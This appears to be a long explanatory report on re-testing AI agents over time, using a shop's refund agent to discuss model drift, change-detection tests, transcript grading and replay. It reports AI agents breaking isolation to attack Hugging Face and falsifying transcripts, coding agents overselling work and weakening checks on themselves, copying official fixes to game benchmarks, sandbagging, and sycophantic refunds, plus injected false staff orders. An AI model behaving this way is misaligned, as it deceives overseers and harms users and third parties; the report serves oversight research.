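Running the sample again too soon may reveal nothing new, but waiting too long leaves the analyst relying on outdated tokens. For file names, the median result hardly depended on the gap between runs, but three weeks was clearly better for the samples that were hardest to identify. For commands, four weeks worked best. The researchers recommend running a sample again after three to four weeks, and add that runs on different machines are more informative than runs on different days.

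The dataset is large, but its evidence on timing is limited. Most samples disappeared quickly, so the week-to-week comparison of behaviour covered 607 malware samples one week after the first run and only 102 after four weeks. The researchers didn't test longer gaps. Nobody cleaned the computers between runs, so some of the change over time reflects malware that had already installed itself and didn't need to repeat those steps.

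The other limits come from how the vendor collected the data. It covers Windows programs from a single year and contains no network events, which earlier research found to vary a great deal. It also leaves out malware that the vendor could already recognise by other means, and malware that changes its file for every victim, because each version would appear on only one computer.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compares machine-learning detectors on traces from sandboxes and from real computers, and suggests how much detection can suffer from relying on sandboxes. Detectors trained and tested on sandbox traces had scored about 95% in earlier studies. In this one, a detector trained on sandbox traces scored only about 17% on traces from real computers. Training it on real-computer traces raised this to about 49%, so the sandbox accounts for a large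 part of the drop but not all of it.

### What a shop could borrow

For a shop with a refund agent, the most useful lesson is to vary the conditions before repeating the same test on a later date. If the shop has time for 500 more simulated conversations, it will probably learn more from new kinds of customers, order histories and tool faults than from repeating the original 500 a few weeks later. However, Avllazagaj and colleagues compared runs of exactly the same file, so time could affect its behaviour only through its surroundings and what earlier runs had left behind. The shop's supplier may have replaced the model since the last test, in which case the date matters much more.

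The shop could also copy the method for choosing an interval. It would list the kinds of improper refund its first test revealed and count the later cases in its transcripts that this list would have helped it recognise. It would then check how many more cases a second test after two, four or eight weeks would have helped it recognise.

The shop should not copy the figures of three machines and three weeks. They depend on how often pieces of file names and commands recurred in Windows malware in 2018, and there is no reason to expect improper refunds to follow the same pattern. Three machines were also enough only to recognise a known program. The shop already knows which agent it is running and wants to find out what harm the agent might do, which is closer to the task that took 39 computers.

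Replaying recorded inputs is also less conclusive for an agent. Balzarotti and colleagues could assume that a program given the same inputs would normally do the same thing. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may refuse a refund in one run and grant it in the next with nothing changed. The approach of Lindorfer and colleagues suits agents better. Testers can run each conversation several times under each set of conditions, then check whether the results differ more between conditions than within them.

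## Recording which agent was tested and noticing when it changes

Unlike a malware sample, the refund agent has no single hash to identify it. If the agent pays a claim in June that it refused in March, the cause may be chance, a change in the test or a change in the agent. The shop can't tell which unless it knows what it tested in March.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's name is not enough to identify which system was tested. A supplier uses the name to route requests to a service, and can change the weights, filters, software and hardware behind it without changing the name. They call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later work out which system it was about. Such a claim may have been true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the system running now.

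### What to record

The shop controls only some of the agent's parts:

| Part | Who controls it | How it can change | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Supplier | The supplier releases a new version or redirects an old name | The full dated name, and the model named in each response |
| Settings | Shop, or the supplier through its defaults | Someone edits a value, or the supplier changes a default | Every value, including defaults |
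| Instructions | Shop, though the supplier may add its own | Staff reword them | The full text and its hash |
| Scaffold | Scaffold vendor | The vendor ships an update, which may install itself | Version number, and a hash of the code if the shop has it |
| Tools and permissions | Shop, courier, payment company | A field changes its meaning, or staff raise a limit | Tool descriptions, limits and a sample response from each tool |
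| Memory | The agent writes it and the shop stores it | It can grow with every conversation | A dated copy and its hash |
| Safeguards | Supplier and shop | The supplier retunes a filter | Known versions, and every refusal |
| Servers | Supplier | The supplier does maintenance or moves traffic | Sample outputs from the day of the test |

The shop can hash anything it holds as a file, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of memory. It can then give each combination a number and record that number on every transcript. Entries that depend on the supplier are harder to track.

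### Why a fixed model name can hide a change

Suppliers often sell dated versions of a model, which customers assume are fixed. OpenAI's interface labelled each response to identify the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account. Each name, including the four dated versions, rotated through 37 to 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

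This rules out using the label as a fingerprint, but it is weaker evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because a new label might mean only different hardware. OpenAI never published exactly what the label covers and has since marked it as deprecated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked the outputs of 19 OpenAI endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) in 2025 and detected no large changes.

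Answers can get worse even when the weights really are fixed. In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Willison, replied that the model file never changes and that the company saw no place "where drift could happen".

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's post-mortem on three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, a server misconfiguration, corrupted some outputs. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for particular chips, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

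Sonnet 4 began giving degraded responses on 5 August, but Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. They were hard to diagnose because the symptoms differed between models and hardware. A shop's refund agent tested in July could have behaved differently in late August even if no entry in the shop's own files had changed.

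Sometimes a different model answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that decline certain requests, including some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a business using the model can name another to take over when a request is declined. Later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. If the shop uses this feature, a customer returning a biology kit might talk to a model the shop has never tested. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the shop should save that field with the transcript.

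The filters can also change while the name stays the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model one day and got a normal answer soon afterwards.

A log can't capture an intervention that the supplier conceals. For a short time after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, some users could get deliberately weakened answers with nothing in the response to show it. Anthropic had limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, though it never targeted refunds. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these interventions visible and give a reason for each flagged request to customers who use the API (the interface through which their software sends requests).

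### Changes outside the model

An agent can also get worse while the model and its API work normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three changes in spring 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users through a notice in the product, and reversed the change on 7 April.
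- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

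Anthropic had tested the new instruction for weeks and found no problem. Its staff were also slow to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions.

Some of the outside evidence came from stored transcripts. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. She could make this comparison because the files from before the change still existed. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms in the two closely match.

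### Memory and learning during use

An agent with memory has no single state for the shop to test, because any conversation may add notes that affect later refunds. The shop can save the memory at regular intervals, test several of the copies and record which notes the agent retrieves in each conversation. If a note causes trouble, staff can delete it.

Deletion would be much harder if the model's weights changed during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. New learning could also overwrite a model's safety training, since the same weights hold both. It would also be unclear when to assign a new version number, whether after a thousand conversations or a million.

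The Initiative suggests logging what a model learns and re-testing it once it has changed by more than a set amount from its tested state. Neither idea is fully developed. Setting that limit requires a measure of change that tracks dangerous behaviour, and a small change in the weights could matter more than a large one. If testing is frequent, the model might also learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer.

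For a model like this, the shop would have to save the weights at intervals and record which saved copy each test result belongs to. If the supplier holds the weights, only the supplier can do that.

### Detecting silent changes

The shop can check for changes it hasn't been told about by regularly sending the agent the same prompts and comparing the answers. Answers vary from run to run even when the agent hasn't changed, so the shop needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of answers plausibly came from the same source.

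Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. An answer had up to 50 tokens, which for a language model are words or parts of words. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which their tokens match. The test statistic is:

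distance = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If answers match at 30 positions on average within each batch but at only 22 between batches, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. The distance should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. To judge whether 16 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as a change, so about one test in twenty on an unchanged model will give a false alarm.

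Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It was much worse at detecting weights stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, they used it to audit 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Testers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to collect the first batch of outputs from the provider on the day of the safety test. They can't collect it later, because the model may have changed by then.

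#### Cheaper checks

A dollar per test adds up if the shop wants to check every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and average the log probability of each candidate token over repeated requests. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* before and after, and there are *n* tokens, the statistic is:

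*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training), though LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, was harder to detect.

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier cases, and none confirmed or explained a change. The main obstacle for the shop is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

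Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model using only the text of its replies. They look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two or more first tokens. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model should then pick the most likely token every time, but on these prompts it still alternates. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so that one token dominates.

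The researchers use five such prompts and ask each three times. If a model is equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt, all three replies will match a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. They found usable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes.

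#### What these checks miss

These methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the change affects refunds. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the model by offering it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and recording how often it picks each one. Their method distinguished all 630 pairs of models they tried. When a provider had only added its own instructions, the method wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test.

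That helps when a customer suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model. The shop also wants to know about added instructions, so many of those 67% would be useful alarms to it. It could use a text-based test to notice changes and the tool test to help work out whether the model is responsible.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. If a provider answers a share *p* of requests with another model, the expected distance in Gao and colleagues' test is only *p*² times what it would be for a complete swap, or one hundredth for a 10% share. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that instead looks for individual replies that would be unusual coming from the claimed model. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. However, it requires scoring the replies under the claimed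 model, which is difficult if the model's weights are secret.

One-token prompts will also miss faults that appear only in long conversations. They would not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which affected sessions that had been idle for an hour but did not affect the API. The shop therefore needs to run some fixed conversations through the whole agent, including one that a customer abandons and later resumes. These cost more, so it might run them once a day.

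A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger safeguard, in which special hardware signs each response with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. This would give the shop something close to a hash of the supplier's part of the agent. The safeguard depends on the supplier's cooperation, and the infrastructure to run it at commercial scale doesn't exist yet.

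### Keeping old versions

Antivirus vendors can run a ten-year-old file because they have a copy. If the shop uses a model with downloadable weights, it can similarly keep and hash the weight files and the software that runs them. With a closed model, it can run an old version only as long as the supplier offers it.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later investigation possible, but the company did not promise that customers could keep using the models. Even if an old model name still works, that doesn't prove the old model is running. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues matched one of their eight changes to a notice from the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

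Saving the weights also preserves only part of the old agent. Suppose the agent refused a refund in March because the courier's system listed the parcel as delivered, and the courier corrected the entry in April. Someone who looks up the order in June will think the agent ignored the evidence. To judge the decision, the shop needs the tool's response as the agent received it, the notes the agent had retrieved from memory and the refund policy in force that day.

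The test record also needs to include the agent's intermediate steps. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) ran a business agent 240 times, and it produced the right final figures in 175 runs. In 162 of those, their checks found at least one deviation, such as a missing step or a tool call with the wrong scope. Some of these deviations were probably harmless, but a log of only the final answers would not have shown them.

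### A record for the refund agent

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 3 March and changes it on 15 June so that it can look at the courier's delivery photos. With invented details, the two records might read:

| Part | Configuration 7, 3 March | Configuration 8, 15 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Version dated 10 January | Same name, and hourly checks detected no change |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, medium reasoning effort | Same |
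| Instructions | Hash begins 4c1e | Hash begins 9ab2; new line: "Refund if the photo shows damage" |
| Scaffold | Version 2.3 | Same |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, messages | Adds delivery photos |
| Permissions | Payment system rejects refunds over £100 | Same, with the same code hash |
| Memory | Empty | 2,140 notes |
| Safeguards | Supplier's standard filter, no substitute model | Same, as far as the shop knows |
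| Servers | Sample outputs saved | New samples match the old ones |

The shop then goes through its earlier results and asks what each one depended on:

| Result from March | Does it still count? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment system blocked all 50 attempted refunds over £100 | Yes | Ordinary code enforces the limit, and that code is the same |
| The agent made no improper refunds in 500 simulated conversations | No | The photos, the new instruction and the notes can all affect its decisions |
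| The agent ignored 40 customer messages posing as orders from staff | No | A photo can now contain a false order too |
| Staff found three refunds in old transcripts that the agent gave only because the customer insisted | Yes, for configuration 7 | The finding is about past conduct, and the cases can serve as new tests |

There is reason to repeat at least a sample of the ordinary claims, as well as those that involve photos, because a new instruction can affect how a model follows the old ones. Vo and colleagues' results suggest that such effects are hard to predict. They compared two versions of an agent's instructions under two scaffolds. On one of their two tasks, the effect of switching versions differed between the scaffolds for all three models. This evidence is preliminary, because they had only ten runs per combination and the two versions differed in content as well as format.

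The shop also changed three things between the records. If configuration 8 starts paying bad claims, staff will want to know whether the photos, the instruction or the notes are responsible. They kept the March versions, so they can restore one part at a time and rerun the same claims.

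## Searching stored agent transcripts with new detectors

Suppose the shop learns in July that AI agents can be sycophantic, and wants to know whether its own agent has been paying refunds just because customers insisted. It has 10,000 stored conversations from the spring, and a grader (a model or person that labels misbehaviour) can read them all without rerunning the agent.

Searching stored transcripts with new detectors is the closest equivalent to an antivirus re-scan, but it can find less. A transcript records only what the agent did on one occasion, whereas a stored file contains the whole program, so a good signature can match harmful code that has never run.

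Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a general method for this kind of search. Adapted to the shop, it would go roughly like this:

1. Staff gather the transcripts, set aside incomplete ones, remove personal details the grader doesn't need and note which agent configuration produced each conversation.
2. They read some of them in full, including very short and very long ones.
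3. They write a rubric, which tells the grader what counts as an improper refund and how to decide.
4. They compare the grader's labels with their own on conversations they didn't use to write the rubric.
5. They run the grader on the whole archive and group the hits by cause.
6. They check a sample of the hits, and a sample of the conversations the grader passed.
7. They change the verdict on any configuration with confirmed cases.

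Free tools automate much of the mechanical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes graders for refusals and signs of evaluation awareness. Another tool, Docent, comes from the research organisation Transluce. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, Docent first applies a rubric to each transcript separately and then groups the results, for example by root cause.

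### Choosing transcripts and writing the rubric

Investigators can easily select too few transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside researchers studied the records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later searched for any use of the agents' main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. The shop could make a similar mistake by searching only conversations that ended in a refund, since a sycophantic agent might also hand out vouchers.

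Keyword searches are easy to run but unreliable. Dubois and colleagues suspected that a model had scored unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test because it was refusing some tasks. They searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the researchers needed a language model to read the transcripts.

A language model that grades transcripts needs a precise rubric. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One of its rubrics covers overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The grader lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence of each in the tool outputs, discards any claim the agent properly qualified, and assesses whether the rest would mislead a reasonable user. The researchers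 tried their rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked the cases the grader rated severe, and rewrote the rubrics. They then had a second model generate an argument that each severe case was innocent, and reviewed the disagreements.

They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9%. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakened a check on its own work without permission. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules that the agent could break. A rate measured in an archive therefore depends heavily on whose conversations the archive contains.

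The shop's rubric could follow the same pattern. The grader would find each refund, check whether the order record and the refund policy support it, and flag the conversation if nothing changed between a refusal and a payment except that the customer asked again.

### Checking the grader

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' labels with people's. One task was to spot test runs in which the agent could see information that gave away the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Counting a flag from either model raised the share caught to 75% and the share wrongly flagged to 20%.

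Both models used the same rubric, but it didn't transfer equally well to new material. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary back-and-forth with the customer for leaked information. The researchers had developed the rubric on examples that included no such conversations. The shop should therefore test a grader on the shop's own transcripts, even if the grader has done well elsewhere.

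Graders have done better on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 agent transcripts for testing them. The best caught 80–90% of cases of two kinds of misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the other transcripts. But if misbehaviour is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means most flags are wrong. Suppose the shop's grader flags 600 of the 10,000 conversations. Staff read 60 of the flagged conversations and confirm nine improper refunds. Each conversation they read stands for ten, so they estimate that 90 flags are right and 510 are wrong.

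Finding out what the grader missed is harder. Suppose staff also read 188 of the 9,400 conversations it passed, so that each stands for 50. If they found no improper refunds, they would estimate that the grader caught all of them. Finding just one would lower that estimate to 64%, or 90 out of 140, because the one stands for 50 missed refunds. Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting and calculated that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases, which they struggled to find.

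They also worked out how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a high rate of misbehaviour. If the true rate is *p* and a reader catches a share *s* of cases, the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is:

(1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts contain a case and the grader catches 80% of them, the chance of finding none falls to about 5% after 75 transcripts. With a grader that catches half, that takes about 120. The shop probably cares about much lower rates. To rule out a rate of one improper refund per 1,000 conversations with a grader that catches 80%, it would need about 3,700 clean transcripts, and more if it wanted to allow for false alarms.

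People's labels aren't perfect either. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers often had reasonable disagreements and could have missed things in long transcripts. The shop can reduce this problem by having two people label the difficult cases separately.

### Using customers' reactions as a guide

A rubric for improper refunds will miss other kinds of problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader search at OpenAI. Models searched past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found.

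Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't check what the user meant or suggest a backup before supplying code that deleted entire rows. In another, it kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

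As a check, Sheahan compared the problems found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The differences between the models matched ones OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is some evidence that the method finds real problems, but we can't tell from "twice as likely" how common violations were or how many occurred in conversations that stayed cheerful.

The second gap would be serious for the shop. Customers who talk the agent into an improper refund are usually pleased, so worsening mood would be more useful for finding honest claims that the agent wrongly refused than for finding improper refunds.

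Sheahan also tested three generations of OpenAI models as graders on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at judging how serious they were. The improvement came mainly from finding more of the problems. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for the job.

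This is the best argument for rereading old transcripts even when nobody has thought of a new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5 might find a problem in a conversation that o1 cleared in early 2025, much as an updated antivirus engine can flag a file that the previous version passed. The experiment doesn't show how many old verdicts would change, because its test set contained an unusually high share of problem cases. The shop could find out by having a new grader check a few hundred conversations that the old one cleared.

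### Finding problems nobody has described

A capable grader can overlook misbehaviour that it hasn't been told about. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a test in which agents fix software bugs. Some agents searched the project's saved history and copied the official fix. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these searches, it called the search "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the trick.

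Hodoscope is a tool that helps people decide where to look in stored transcripts and leaves the judgement to them. A model writes a short description of each action an agent took, leaving out details of the particular task. The software places similar descriptions near each other on a map, then highlights areas where one group of transcripts has many more actions than the others. A reviewer clicks on a few points in those areas and reads what the agents did.

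The researchers used it to compare models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One area of the map stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been recovering the original code from the project's history. The people who ran the test closed the loophole and retested the models. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

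Each of the researchers' three investigations took under ten minutes of reading. The shop could use the same approach to compare conversations from March with those from June, or refunds the agent approved with those staff approved. It would work badly if every group had the same fault, because comparing them would not reveal it.

### Published results that changed

Re-reading transcripts has also overturned results on the airline version of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark whose retail version resembles the shop's own test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used models to check whether transcripts from 13 agents should have passed. They then checked the 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. In some, the supposedly correct answer broke the airline's policy.

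The score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents had passed under 2% of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to raise the average. The hand checks are therefore better evidence than the higher score of whether the tasks really were faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the same transcripts to examine 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A shop choosing between them could not have learned this from the published scores.

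Sometimes the fault is in the testing software. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. After paying for the runs, they used Docent to help find that one scaffold's example conversations included actual tasks from the airline test. They had to withdraw that scaffold's results.

A year later, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reported another error in the leaderboard's airline results. A general-purpose scaffold appeared to be 13 percentage points worse than one designed for the test. But the test software graded only conversations that ended in certain ways and recorded the rest as failures. About half of the general-purpose scaffold's conversations ended differently, so they were never graded. When Liu applied the recorded actions to a copy of the test's database and graded the result,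 the gap disappeared.

Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the general-purpose scaffold improved only from 28% to 33%. Even so, the original comparison was wrong, and the leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. By early November 2026 they had added a warning but left the old scores in place. This is like an antivirus vendor telling customers that a verdict is wrong while continuing to distribute it.

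### Gaps and errors in transcripts

Finding no problems in the archive doesn't show how the agent would behave in situations it never met. If no customer has sent the shop a photo containing a false instruction, the shop has to run the agent on such a photo to learn whether it would obey.

Transcripts may also omit the model's reasoning. METR found that graders needed the reasoning to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, because the final output often shows no sign of it. Reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The shop can probably catch most unsupported refunds from the order records and tool calls alone, but it may not learn why the agent approved them.

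Effects outside the conversation can also go unrecorded. *AgentSpy* (2026) monitors an agent's actions at the operating-system level. Among tasks where every run passed the tests, it found that agents did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the test's grading files in 7%. For the shop, the payment company's records serve a similar purpose by showing whether a refund went through and whether it went through twice.

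Omissions are harder to spot than actions. Transluce's researchers found that graders had to check an entire transcript to establish that an agent had skipped a required review. They also couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code.

Stored transcripts may be wrong. Liu found that 68% of the leaderboard's 2,334 public airline transcripts contained actions by the grading software, stored as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the transcript showed the complete correct sequence of actions. In the Hugging Face case, agents had deliberately falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, though it couldn't rule out more successful tampering. A shop can guard against both problems by having the payment system and other tools keep their own logs, which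 the agent can't edit.

The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much people may have to rely on AI to read transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and it produced over a thousand pages. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Some of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop with short refund conversations can check far more of its grader's work by hand.

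### Deletion and privacy

Transcripts contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop can't keep them all forever. If it deletes conversations after 90 days, it will have none from March by July. It then can't check the configuration it tested in March for a problem it discovers in July.

Privacy settings shrink the archive further. OpenAI searched only conversations from users who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Users who refuse may use ChatGPT for more sensitive things, and if so, the search will tend to miss the problems that affect them.

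Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to what remains. Careless removal can destroy evidence, though. If the shop deletes every address, it can no longer see that five customers with broken vases live in the same flat. Replacing each address with a code that stays the same across conversations would preserve the pattern but make the customers easier to identify.

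Before deleting a batch of transcripts, the shop can run its current graders on it and keep the results, the configuration number and anonymised copies of any confirmed cases. It can use those cases to test later versions of the agent, but it can't search the deleted transcripts for a kind of misbehaviour it learns about later.

### When only the grader has changed

A new grader can produce a different verdict on the same conduct. Liu re-graded 800 stored airline runs from τ²-bench after its maintainers revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The verdict changed on 77 runs, some to pass and some to fail, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

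Re-grading can also go wrong. For four sets of stored runs on telecom support tasks, the software misidentified the type of run and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The software issued warnings about individual steps but still printed a final score.

Suppose the shop's old grader found three improper refunds per 1,000 conversations in March, and its new grader finds nine per 1,000 in June. The agent may have become worse, or the new grader may be better at finding the same fault. The shop can tell which only if it has kept the March conversations and runs the new grader on them too. If the new grader also finds about nine per 1,000 in March, the agent probably hasn't changed, and the old grader missed improper refunds in March. The shop should also record the grader's model and rubric with every verdict, and read a sample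 of the conversations on which the two graders disagree.

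## Replaying past work through the agent

The March conversations record what the shop's agent did in March. To find out how today's version would handle the same customers, the shop has to replay the opening of each conversation and see how the agent continues.

The most detailed study of replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave before they released it. Their method has five steps:

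1. They randomly sample real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and discard the rest.
2. They give each opening to the new model, which writes the next response.
3. They run an automated audit that searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour they weren't already tracking.
4. They fix the graders' instructions and measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
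5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer told the shop in March that a vase had arrived broken. The agent asked for a photo, and the customer replied that she had thrown the vase away. The shop cuts the conversation there and has today's version of the agent generate the next response, which might be a refund, a refusal or a handover to staff. Repeating this with 2,000 conversations lets the shop estimate how often today's version would give a refund when it shouldn't.

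The same steps can re-test an agent that is already in use, and can help to explain a change in its behaviour. Suppose improper refunds rise from 2 per 1,000 conversations in March to 8 per 1,000 in late June. The shop introduced configuration 8 on 15 June, but its customers may have changed too. It kept configuration 7, so it can replay both sets of conversations through both versions. With invented results, the rates per 1,000 might be:

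| | March conversations | June conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Configuration 8 | 3 | 8 |

Here the new configuration makes little difference. Most of the rise comes from changes in what customers ask for, so going back to configuration 7 would hardly help.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had let the company use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include lying about tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

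The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved their replay software and registered new ones after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates yet, so the new forecasts were a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the release.

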